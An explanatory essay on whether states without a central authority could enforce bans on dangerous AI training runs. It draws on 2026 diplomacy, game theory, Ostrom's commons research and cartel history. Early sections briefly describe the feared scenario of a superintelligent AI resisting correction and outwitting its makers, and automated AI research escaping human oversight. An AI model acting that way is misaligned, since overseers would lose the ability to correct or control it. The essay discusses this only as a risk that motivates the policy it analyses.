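# Can an International Coalition Without a Single Controller Enforce Bans on Dangerous AI Experiments?

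## What would be banned, and what does it mean that nobody is in control?

Under a proposed ban on dangerous AI experiments, states would agree to forbid any training run or research that they think might cause a catastrophe. In many versions, the states would form a coalition, monitor one another and deal with violators themselves, without a world government above them. States have tried to ban poison gas, germ weapons and nuclear tests on roughly these terms, with mixed results.

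### The work that a ban would forbid

Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing it line by line. They start with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and feed the model enormous amounts of text or other data. After each batch, a computer adjusts the parameters so that the model's predictions get slightly better. The whole process is called a training run. A large run uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the resulting model often has abilities that its makers did not design and that they discover only by testing it.

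Compute is the computing power that goes into all this. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. For the common kind of language model, a rule of thumb gives the total, where a token is a word or a piece of one:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 50,000 chips will take about 70 days. People who want to regulate AI often start with compute because a run of this size needs a large building, a lot of electricity, and chips that very few companies can make.

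Some researchers want to stop part of this work because they expect it to produce superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, before anyone knows how to keep such a system under control. A system that had unintended aims and could outwit its makers might resist correction, and they might not get a second attempt. They also worry that the experiments themselves are dangerous, because a sufficiently capable model, unlike a bomb in storage, could do harm while its makers are still testing it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods that today's models use, both signed. Opponents reply that nobody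 has a precise test for where superintelligence begins, that a broad rule would block useful research, and that banned research might continue in secret.

The complaint about definition has merit. Superintelligence is an outcome, but inspectors can only check activities, so a workable ban has to prohibit some activity that leads toward it.

The simplest ban to write is a limit on the compute used in a training run. The European Union's AI Act already has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, though crossing it only places extra duties on developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that argues for a halt to advanced AI development, has drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above such a threshold. However, compute is only a proxy for danger. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a run just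 under the limit will produce a model that once took eight times as much compute.

A ban could also cover AI systems that do AI research. These software agents propose a change to a model, write the code, run the test and keep what works, with decreasing human supervision or none. The fear is a feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor until human oversight cannot keep pace. This could happen without any single enormous training run, and from the outside much of the banned activity would look like ordinary data centre work.

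Research on better training methods is the broadest category a ban could cover. Developing a new training algorithm may take only a few people and a modest number of chips, and the result is an idea, which nobody can contain once it spreads. This work is also the closest to ordinary computer science, so banning it would intrude most on people who mean no harm. A coalition might well prefer to leave it unrestricted, but a ceiling on training runs weakens as methods improve, and automated researchers would improve them faster. A coalition that starts with a ceiling will eventually have to lower it, perhaps repeatedly, or restrict the research itself.

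### Four jobs, and who might do them

Whatever it targets, a ban involves four jobs. Somebody has to set the rule, including any threshold and later changes. Somebody has to detect breaches. Somebody has to judge whether a suspicious pattern of chip purchases and power use was a forbidden run, and who was behind it. Finally, somebody has to act on that verdict, with anything from a public accusation to sanctions or force.

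A single controller would be one body or state that could force all the others to obey. Without one, each job can still be done by one body or shared among many, and existing arrangements freely combine the two.

| Job | UN Security Council | Inspectorate under a treaty | Loose group of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | The Council, by a resolution that binds all UN members | The member states, by negotiation | Each government, in step with the others |
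| Detecting breaches | Members, agencies and expert panels that report to the Council | The inspectors | Each state's own intelligence services |
| Judging them | The Council, by vote | Usually a board of member states, on the inspectors' evidence | Each government for itself |
| Acting on them | Members, on the Council's orders or with its permission | Member states, or the Security Council | Any government that is willing |

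On paper, the UN Security Council comes closest to being a controller. Its fifteen members can declare a threat to the peace, order sanctions and authorise force, and all 193 UN member states have promised in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. It has occasionally made general law, as in 2004, when it required every state to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups. Yet it has no army, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, can each veto its decisions, as can Russia, France and Britain. The Council could therefore act as a central authority for an AI ban over at most 188 countries, or fewer if a country with a veto protects its allies, and it would have no power over the states whose experiments matter most.

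The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that civil nuclear material stays in civil use, is in the middle of the scale. It centralises detection almost completely but has very little power to punish. Its board, which consists of states, can find a country in breach and report it to the Security Council. Bodies such as the Australia Group are at the least centralised end. Its members, some forty governments, coordinate their export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons without a treaty.

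"Nobody is in control" can describe very different arrangements. A coalition might have one rulebook, a professional inspectorate and a standing panel to weigh evidence, and still leave punishment to its members. The dispute over central authority is mostly about who punishes violations. It is also partly about who judges the evidence, since the accused state and the states that would bear the cost of sanctions all have reasons to find it unconvincing.

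Thomas Hobbes stated the objection to every shared arrangement in 1651, when he wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words." Each state may prefer that all abstain from the forbidden work, but it also stands to gain by continuing alone, and it fears holding back while a rival continues. No court can fine a government that cheats. The other members can punish it, but doing so harms them too, and each would rather leave it to others. Every state can see this in advance, so it stays out, or signs and cheats. The argument is stronger for AI. A ban on chemical weapons can survive a few violations, whereas one forbidden AI experiment that goes wrong, or that gives its owner a decisive lead, might leave nobody able to respond. On this reasoning, a ban needs an authority that can overrule any state. Such an authority is part of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world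 order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No treaty forbids any AI experiment, and no government has enacted a domestic ban on superintelligence. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit its development, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress.

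People inside the industry have also pushed for limits, though mostly for something milder than a ban. In a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By mid-September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made public commitments on a slowdown, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that governments be able to block risky training and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

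Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman took the case to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Amodei's plan in three stages. It would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Next would come systems for governments to verify one another's commitments, and then a global alert system. The weapons ban would forbid a use of AI and leave every training run lawful, but the stages do correspond to setting a rule and detecting breaches. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents, and told the Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, argued at the same meeting that the bigger risk was control of AI by a few companies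 and countries. Roytburg adds that a few well-funded companies could most easily afford the kind of testing and verification the two chief executives want.

So far, governments have only held talks, chiefly between Washington and Beijing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this their first dialogue on AI, although officials had met on the subject in Geneva in 2024. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Despite its name, the dialogue is about AI in general. President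 Trump calls all AI "super intelligence" because, he says, "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House said that Xi had agreed to the term.

Both governments confirmed the incident channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) but have disclosed little about it. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted at the time that the White House did not define an incident. Seven weeks later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Bessent did add that the two sides would share methods of testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

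Of the four jobs, such a channel contributes only to detection, and it covers only what a government chooses to report about itself. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that these arrangements are not arms control, because they include no verification or enforcement. Lonergan classes them with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made the United States and the Soviet Union more transparent to each other and lowered the risk of accidental escalation. That classification seems right. The channel may still matter for a later ban, because a government that suspects a violation needs somewhere to raise it before taking drastic action.

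After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). This goes beyond a 2024 understanding in which Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But it applies to armies, so no laboratory would have to change anything because of it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that by 28 November neither side had explained how the new understanding would work in practice.

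At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination to keep the technology under human control. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had said in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. One founding member, Pakistan, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a means of denying technology to others. American policy therefore explicitly rules out a single controller but not agreements between sovereign states, although Washington has shown no interest in one that would restrain American companies. Bessent maintains that American laboratories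 must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs as the main unfinished business. Stan reports that the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

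## When can an agreement hold with no one above the parties to enforce it?

Hobbes's objection has a standard modern form in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two states have agreed not to run some dangerous AI experiment, and each must decide privately whether to comply. If both comply, each gets a payoff c. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater gets t (for temptation) and the state that complied gets s. If both cheat, each gets p. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs to state A.

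| | State B complies | State B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| State A complies | c = 3 | s = 0 |
| State A cheats | t = 5 | p = 1 |

A does better by cheating whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B complies and 1 instead of 0 if B cheats. The same is true for B, so both cheat and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by complying. This is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to inform on each other.

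In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. The players did not cheat in every round, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). John Nash, who commented on a draft of the results, pointed out that they could learn little from this about how to play a single round. He also described a strategy for the repeated game, which game theorists now call grim, in which a player complies until the other side cheats and then cheats forever.

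### What repetition changes

States that accept a ban have to decide again every month or year whether to keep it. Suppose a payoff one period from now is worth d times the same payoff today, where the discount factor d lies between 0 and 1. A low d can mean that a government is impatient or that it doubts the arrangement will last another period, and the mathematics is the same in both cases.

If both states play grim, complying for ever is worth c + dc + d²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − d). A state that cheats gets t once and p in every period after that, worth t + dp/(1 − d) in total. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

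d ≥ (t − c) / (t − p)

With the numbers in the table, the right-hand side is 2/4. A state that values the next period at least half as much as this one therefore has reason to keep the ban without being forced to, which makes the agreement self-enforcing.

So far the other side notices cheating after one period. If cheating goes unseen for L periods, the cheat collects t in each of them before the agreement breaks down, and the condition becomes

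dᴸ ≥ (t − c) / (t − p)

A state with d = 0.9 is fairly patient. Since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, the ban holds with a detection lag of up to six periods but fails with a lag of seven. Complying forever is worth 30 to this state, while cheating is worth 28.7 if it stays hidden for six periods and 30.9 for seven.

A real cheat would rarely know how long it had. Suppose instead that inspectors have a chance q of catching it in each period. Compliance then holds if

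q ≥ (1 − d)(t − c) / (d(c − p))

which is about 0.11 here. That is a surprisingly low figure. At that rate a cheat lasts nine periods on average before inspectors find it, yet the ban holds, whereas seven guaranteed periods were already too many. The reason is that the early periods count most, and a cheat facing random inspections might lose them. Surprise visits should therefore deter better than a timetable with the same average delay.

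All these conditions get harder to meet as the payoff from cheating, t, grows. With d = 0.9 and the other payoffs unchanged, cheating is the better choice whenever t is above 21, even if detection is certain and comes after a single period. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might well put t that high. One violation might also end the game, leaving no later periods in which to punish anyone.

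Cooperation can also break down if both sides know when it will end. Nobody can punish cheating in the last period, so both sides cheat then. Cheating one period earlier therefore can't make the last period any worse, so both cheat then too, and the same reasoning runs back to the start. In theory, this makes a ban with a fixed expiry date weaker than one with no known end date, like the Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition. But the argument deserves limited weight because it requires each side to be certain that the other will follow the whole chain of reasoning. If each thinks there is even a small chance that the other simply reciprocates, both may comply until shortly before the end, as people in experiments often do.

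### Possible is not the same as likely

Game theorists call the general version of this result the folk theorem. Each player has a floor, which is the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. If the game repeats endlessly and the players care enough about the future, any achievable combination of average payoffs that gives every player more than its floor can result from an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own conduct alone.

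A threat that nobody would carry out could still satisfy that definition. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, therefore proved a stricter version, in which the parties who make each threat have an interest in carrying it out. Their proof covers any two-player game, but with more players it needs a further condition, which ensures that the group can reward those who punish. They also give a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold as the example above. If d is below one half, the only equilibrium is to cheat in every period, and at exactly one half lasting cooperation becomes possible.

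Under the assumptions of the folk theorem, an agreement can hold with no one above the parties to enforce it. But the theorem is a poor guide to what states will do, because cheating in every period is also an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that for any percentage, there is an equilibrium in which the two sides cooperate exactly that often.

Different good equilibria also favour different parties. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, an online essay, describes how players who hold out for incompatible versions of cooperation can end up punishing each other forever. States negotiating an AI ban could easily get into this position, because each could sincerely want a ban and still regard another's version as cheating. For example, whichever country is ahead would benefit from a ceiling on training runs at today's level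 and lose the most from a much lower one.

The success of a policy of reciprocity depends on who else is playing. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated game against one another. The winner of the first was tit for tat, which complied in the opening round and then copied the other side's last move. It also won the second, against entrants who had studied the first. But in a close replication some twenty years later, it finished fourteenth out of fifty.

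### Punishing the innocent

In the calculations above, nobody accuses a compliant state. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked what happens when the evidence is less reliable. They modeled a cartel, a group of firms that agree to limit output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price drops if a firm overproduces, but also if customers buy less.

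The firms in a cartel agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then go back to limiting output. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a return to competition more likely, and the cartel holds as long as the expected loss from that added risk outweighs the gain.

In this model, low demand sometimes sets off price wars even though no firm ever cheats. Every firm can work out that its partners have done nothing wrong, but they must still go through with the price war, because if the cartel excused bad luck, its members would have no reason not to cheat later. Green and Porter illustrate this with a 2.5 per cent chance of a false alarm each week and price wars that last ten weeks, figures close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s. Such a cartel has about one price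 war a year, so its members spend a fifth of their time in price wars.

False alarms can be added to the example of the ban. Let f be the chance, in each period, that the agreement breaks down for good although everyone is complying, and let q now be the chance that it breaks down in a period when someone cheats. The condition becomes

q ≥ f + (1 − d(1 − f))(t − c) / (d(c − p))

If f is zero, this is the earlier formula and q must be at least 0.11, but if f is 0.1, q must be at least 0.31. A state that expects the ban to collapse eventually because of a mistake has less to lose by breaking it, so inspectors have to catch real violations much more reliably.

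A coalition of states could avoid some of this waste. The firms in Green and Porter's model all sell the same product at the same price, so they cannot single out a suspect and must punish everyone at once. If the evidence against one state is good enough, the other coalition members can penalise that state and keep the ban going among themselves. Identifying the violator therefore matters even when nobody doubts that a violation took place.

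### Who carries out the threat

Punishing a violator burdens the party that does it but benefits all the parties, so each is tempted to leave the punishing to others. Thompson (2009) calls this temptation the sanctioners' dilemma in *The rational enforcement of international law*.

Fudenberg and Maskin's answer is to punish anyone who fails to punish a violator, then anyone who fails to punish them, and so on. This works in a proof, but real governments would have to sanction a friendly country for refusing to sanction a powerful one, and it is hard to imagine many doing so.

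Thompson offers a more practical answer with a model of three states. One considers a violation, a powerful state decides whether to impose sanctions, and a third, representing the rest of the world, supports or opposes them. Imposing sanctions hurts the powerful state materially, and also politically if the others see it as aggression. The powerful state will still impose them if the violation would hurt it more than the material and political harm combined. The first state will comply if it expects sanctions and expects them to hurt more than complying would.

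A powerful state may have so much at stake that it gains by punishing a violator even if it bears the burden alone. It may also want a reputation for toughness, or fear that one unpunished breach will lead to others. Sanctions are easiest to impose on a much weaker country whose violation is obvious. An AI ban would often lack that advantage, since the two leading AI powers are also the hardest states to punish.

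International institutions can help even if they cannot compel anyone. By clarifying the rule and establishing the facts, they make it easier for other governments to support a sanctioner, which makes imposing sanctions less politically difficult. Thompson's example is the reversal of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, where the United States had the Security Council's backing and received large contributions in cash and in kind. This suggests that a coalition could gain a lot by judging violations centrally while leaving punishment to its members. Thompson also warns against judging sanctions by the most publicised cases. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so the sanctions we see come mostly from difficult cases, in which the threat has already failed.

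States may also decide to forgive a breach. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) argues that grim punishment hurts the innocent side as well as the guilty one, so both would do better to overlook the breach and start again. If both sides foresee this, the threat of punishment won't deter either of them.

Their remedy is a kind of penance in which the cheat complies for a while as the other side cheats, and then cooperation resumes. One period is enough in the example above, because the cheat gains 2 by taking 5 instead of 3 but gives up 3 a period later, a loss worth 2.7 when d = 0.9. If the cheat refuses, the penance starts again. The injured side gets 5 during the penance, so it has no reason to waive it. Farrell and Maskin prove that two sufficiently patient players in a prisoner's dilemma like this one can sustain any outcome the folk theorem allows, even if they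 can renegotiate. In some other games, renegotiation rules out cooperation entirely.

Grim and penance are both hard to apply to AI because the injured side punishes by doing the forbidden thing itself. A state that answered one dangerous experiment with another would add to the danger, whereas a cartel may be able to tolerate price cuts as punishment. Thompson mentions the same difficulty with human rights, where no government could credibly threaten to mistreat its own people because another had done so. Members of an AI coalition would need some other penalty, such as trade sanctions or the surrender of chips, and in most cases they would lose something by imposing it.

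### If each side would rather hold back

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that each state would most like to cheat while the others comply. This may be wrong for an experiment that could kill the cheating state's own citizens. If each state prefers restraint as long as the others also hold back, the game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

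In a typical version, each hunter's share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and waiting for the stag alone is worth nothing. Hunters who trust each other need no enforcement, because neither gains by leaving. But a hunter should stay only if the other is more than 75 per cent likely to stay too. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats both possibilities as equally likely, goes after the hare.

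Analysts disagree about which game describes AI. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race to build AI with broadly human abilities as a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They start from the assumptions usually used to justify racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. On those assumptions, they argue, a race makes war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy more likely, so states that want to survive should prefer to stop together.

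Much of this disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose that cheating alone still brings 5 if all goes well, but the experiment might end in a catastrophe worth −20. Cheating alone then beats mutual restraint only if the chance of catastrophe is below 8 per cent. A government that puts the risk at 2 per cent faces a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts it at 20 per cent would rather nobody ran the experiment, itself included.

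One optimistic government is enough to bring the dilemma back. If one government will cheat whatever the other does, and the other knows this, the other will cheat too if it would rather race than be left behind. This also makes it hard to tell from a government's behaviour which game it thinks it is playing. Bessent's case for keeping the American lead fits both games, because in both the best response to a racing rival is to race.

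Whether an agreement can hold without an enforcer may also depend on the activity it bans. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, separates building nuclear weapons from using them. Suppose that building them takes 1 unit of a country's resources, and that a country that gets there first can take 2 units from its rival. Each country then does better by building, whether or not its rival builds, so both use up 1 unit and end in a standoff. But a country that expects retaliation gains nothing by firing first. An AI experiment that might destroy whoever runs it is in some ways like firing the weapon, even if it looks more like building one.

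Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. This example uses the original payoffs with d = 0.9, and each state chooses between two policies: comply until it discovers cheating, or cheat secretly from the start. Over time, two compliers get 30 each and two cheats get 10 each. The table shows the value of cheating on a complier, and how sure a state must be that the other will comply before complying makes sense.

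| Periods before discovery | Value of cheating on a complier | Confidence needed to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 6% |
| 3 | 20.8 | 23% |
| 5 | 26.4 | 53% |
| 6 | 28.7 | 79% |
| 7 | 30.9 | No level is enough |

If discovering cheating takes one period, a government can reasonably comply even when it thinks its rival will probably cheat, because it loses little before it finds out. If discovery takes six periods, the ban still passes the earlier test, but a government that is only 70 per cent sure that its rival will comply should break it. Quick detection is valuable partly because it lets states cooperate even when they distrust each other.

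Larger groups need more trust if success depends on everyone. In the hunting example, a hunter who needs all nine partners would have to think each one about 97 per cent reliable. A single cheat can also leave the others worse off than if nobody had cooperated, rather than just free-riding on their efforts. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such a cheat a foul dealer. His example is disarmament, where one holdout can subjugate everyone who disarmed. A state that secretly gained a decisive military lead from banned AI work would also be a foul dealer.

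### Villages that police themselves

Outside game theory, people do enforce rules on one another. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures, irrigation systems and other shared resources. She found that some communities had avoided ruining them under rules they made and policed themselves, while others had failed. The successes were counterexamples to the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument that users would ruin a shared resource unless it passed into private or state ownership.

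In Alanya, Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots each September and then moved by one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The scheme needed hardly any inspectors, because whoever was due at a good spot would be there in the morning and would notice at once if someone else had taken it.

*Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists eight features that lasting arrangements tended to share. It is clear who may use the resource, and most people affected by the rules can help change them. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences, and there is a cheap way to settle disputes. Ostrom's *Design Principles of Robust Property-Rights Institutions* emphasises that users monitor and punish one another at their own expense, which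 conventional theory would not predict.

The evidence for these principles is fairly good. Resilience Alliance's *Revisiting Ostrom's Design principles for community-based Natural Resource Management* reports that Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found the principles well supported, though they split three of them into parts. In laboratory experiments that Ostrom described in *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), people who could talk to each other took less from a shared resource and earned more together, even though nothing bound them to their promises. Studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world also cast doubt on the idea that governments always manage such resources better than their users do.

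It is less clear how much of this applies to states. *Design principles for global commons* (Stern, 2011) concludes that Ostrom's principles remain largely valid for global resources and the risks of emerging technologies, but need some changes. The rule that penalties start small fits an AI ban much less well than a village fishery, because a first offence might cause a catastrophe rather than the loss of a few fish. Training runs are also harder to observe than fishing, because they happen inside data centres, while fishers can see each other's boats.

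Ostrom's villages also had some authority above them. One of her eight principles is that outside governments recognise the users' right to organise, and in many places a user could eventually go to court. The cases are good evidence that a central authority need not do the policing, but weaker evidence about what happens when no such authority exists, as among states. States do have an easier task than villagers in one respect, because they have fewer parties to monitor. Alanya had about a hundred fishers, and far fewer countries than that can carry out the largest training runs.

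## What do cartels show about agreements that no court will enforce?

For well over a century, firms in cartels have tested whether an agreement can hold without anyone to enforce it. Each member can earn more by secretly undercutting the others, and none can take a cheat to court. American and European law now forbids almost all private cartels. Many were legal in other times and places, but their members generally assumed that no court would enforce the contracts they signed. Prosecutors' files, public registers and company archives hold good records of both legal and illegal cartels.

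### Catching a secret price cut

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) argued that enforcing a cartel basically means detecting secret price cuts. Once rivals know about a cut, they match it, and the cheat gains nothing. If members detect cheating slowly, they can agree only to limited restraint, keeping the price close to the competitive level so that nobody has much to gain by undercutting it.

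Suppose there is a chance p that some rival hears about any one discount. If a firm gives discounts to n customers, the chance that at least one of them gets out is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent, this comes to 63 per cent for 100 customers and more than 99.99 per cent for 1,000. A firm can therefore favour one large customer in secret, but not a thousand small ones. The same arithmetic would apply to the staff and suppliers of a banned AI project if each had a small, independent chance of giving it away. A project that needed thousands of people would be very hard to hide, though one that needed only ten might stay secret.

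When a cartel member secretly cuts its price, the other firms often have to infer it from the customers they lose. Stigler calculated how much a cheat could gain before those losses looked suspicious. In one example, two firms share 20 customers, each with a 95 per cent chance of returning to its usual seller, and a firm suspects cheating once its losses are one standard deviation above average. The cheat can then add 6.9 per cent to its sales unnoticed. With 400 customers it can add only 1.5 per cent, because random variation in losses is smaller relative to total sales.

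*Introduction to Stiglers Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares detecting cheating in a cartel to judging whether a die is loaded. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky, since a fair die produces at least that many losses about one time in twelve. Losing 400 rounds out of 1,000 is practically impossible unless the die is loaded. Firms that sell to the same customers every month can collect enough observations to detect cheating this way, but a government that suspects a rival of one forbidden training run cannot, so it would need more direct evidence.

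### How long cartels last, and what ends them

Stigler thought that the temptation to cheat made cartels fundamentally unstable. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, compared this view with several large samples of cartels and with detailed case studies of 19 industries. Average cartel life in the large samples ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. The 19 industries had 50 cartels, with a median life of six years. A few extremely long-lived cartels raised the mean to 14. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before it first broke down, while an attempt to fix the price of aluminium phosphide in 1990 collapsed within the year because one major producer refused to cooperate.

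Levenstein and Suslow point out that about 60 per cent of new American firms close or leave their market within five years. By that standard, a cartel lifespan of six years is similar to that of other business ventures.

In the case studies, new competitors ended just over a third of the cartels, failed bargaining about a quarter, and wars and legal action roughly another quarter. Cheating ended fewer than one in ten. Cheating looks more common in the large samples, where "cheating and disagreement" ended between 24 and 59 per cent of cartels, but that category combines secret cheating with open quarrels. The case studies separate the two, although scholars tend to choose cartels that were successful enough to leave good records.

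Cartels cannot ignore cheating. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that it became a secondary problem in durable cartels because the firms invested so much in watching each other. These firms still had difficulty revising the deal when costs, demand or membership changed. An AI coalition would face the same difficulty every time it had to lower its ceiling on compute.

Levenstein and Suslow's later study of international cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), found that cartels with a compensation scheme, meaning a plan for handling variations in demand, were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels," they write. Some of the causation probably runs the other way, because a failing cartel has more cheating to punish. Even so, the finding counts against the idea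 that frequent, harsh punishment keeps agreements together.

### Price wars on the railways

The Joint Executive Committee, the railway cartel behind Green and Porter's figures, set rates and market shares for freight travelling east from Chicago, most of it grain. In 1983 Robert Porter tested whether changes in costs and demand alone could explain the swings in its prices. He rejected that explanation and concluded that the railways had been switching between cooperation and price wars.

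Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, went back to Porter's data, which cover 328 weeks. Porter's method classed 246 of those weeks as cooperative, while press reports from the time indicate 203. Price wars therefore took up roughly 25% to 38% of the period.

Mariuzzo and Walsh used the prices of grain for immediate and future delivery to reconstruct traders' expectations and find out what set off the price wars. The wars tended to follow surprises in the New York grain market. Unusual shifts in market share, which might have been a sign of cheating, did not explain them. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, had already found some support for Green and Porter's theory that bad luck can set off price wars.

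It is debatable whether the railways' arrangement worked. Levenstein and Suslow call it the least stable cartel in their case studies, and argue that an actual price war, as opposed to the threat of one, is rarely a sign of success. Customers also learned to exploit the arrangement, with grain brokers storing their goods in Chicago until the next breakdown.

If an AI coalition suspended its ban whenever the evidence suggested a violation, and did so as often as the railways did, its members would be free to run dangerous experiments at least a quarter of the time, often because of a false alarm.

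### Sugar refiners who investigated first

Some later cartels handled suspicion better. In December 1927, fourteen firms with nearly all of America's cane sugar refining capacity founded the Sugar Institute. Its meetings are unusually well documented because Louis Placé, an executive at one of the refiners, wrote more than 500 pages of candid notes on them. David Genesove and Wallace Mullin used these notes in their 2001 study, which Levenstein and Suslow discuss at length.

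The Institute did not fix prices directly, but it made members announce their prices openly and banned practices that could disguise a discount. A refiner could, for example, send good sugar to a favoured customer and invoice it as water-damaged, so members had to report the details of every sale of damaged sugar. Whenever refiners found a new way around the rules, the Institute tried to close it off at its weekly meetings. When large buyers in Buffalo asked for delivery by barge, the Institute refused, even though the buyers would have paid the higher rail rate, because it feared that barges would make secret discounts easier. Despite such drawbacks, the refiners' profit margin as a share of the sugar price more than doubled.

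A refiner that suspected another of cheating usually had to make its case at a meeting. In March 1929 the American refinery accused a competitor, Federal, of giving a hidden discount by loading barges without charge. Federal replied that its contracts said "free on board" and it had taken the words literally. Another time, an investigator produced an invoice that seemed to prove a forbidden sale. Placé examined it and decided that it only reflected the accused firm's bookkeeping method, and the Institute told the other refiners about the mistake.

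There was plenty of real cheating too. A guilty refiner typically confessed or blamed its broker, then stopped, and the others took no further action. If the cheating continued, they matched it in kind. When a refiner openly cut its rail charges, for instance, its rivals cut theirs to the same level. Members threatened to abandon the whole code only in the South, where violations were widespread.

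The refiners therefore accepted some cheating to avoid punishing the innocent, whereas the firms in Green and Porter's model punish the innocent to deter cheating. The refiners' experience is good evidence that a group with no power to compel its members can still hear accusations, weigh evidence and tell a misunderstanding from a breach. An AI coalition would need a forum for doing the same, because its rules would also have gaps and honest laboratories would sometimes read them differently.

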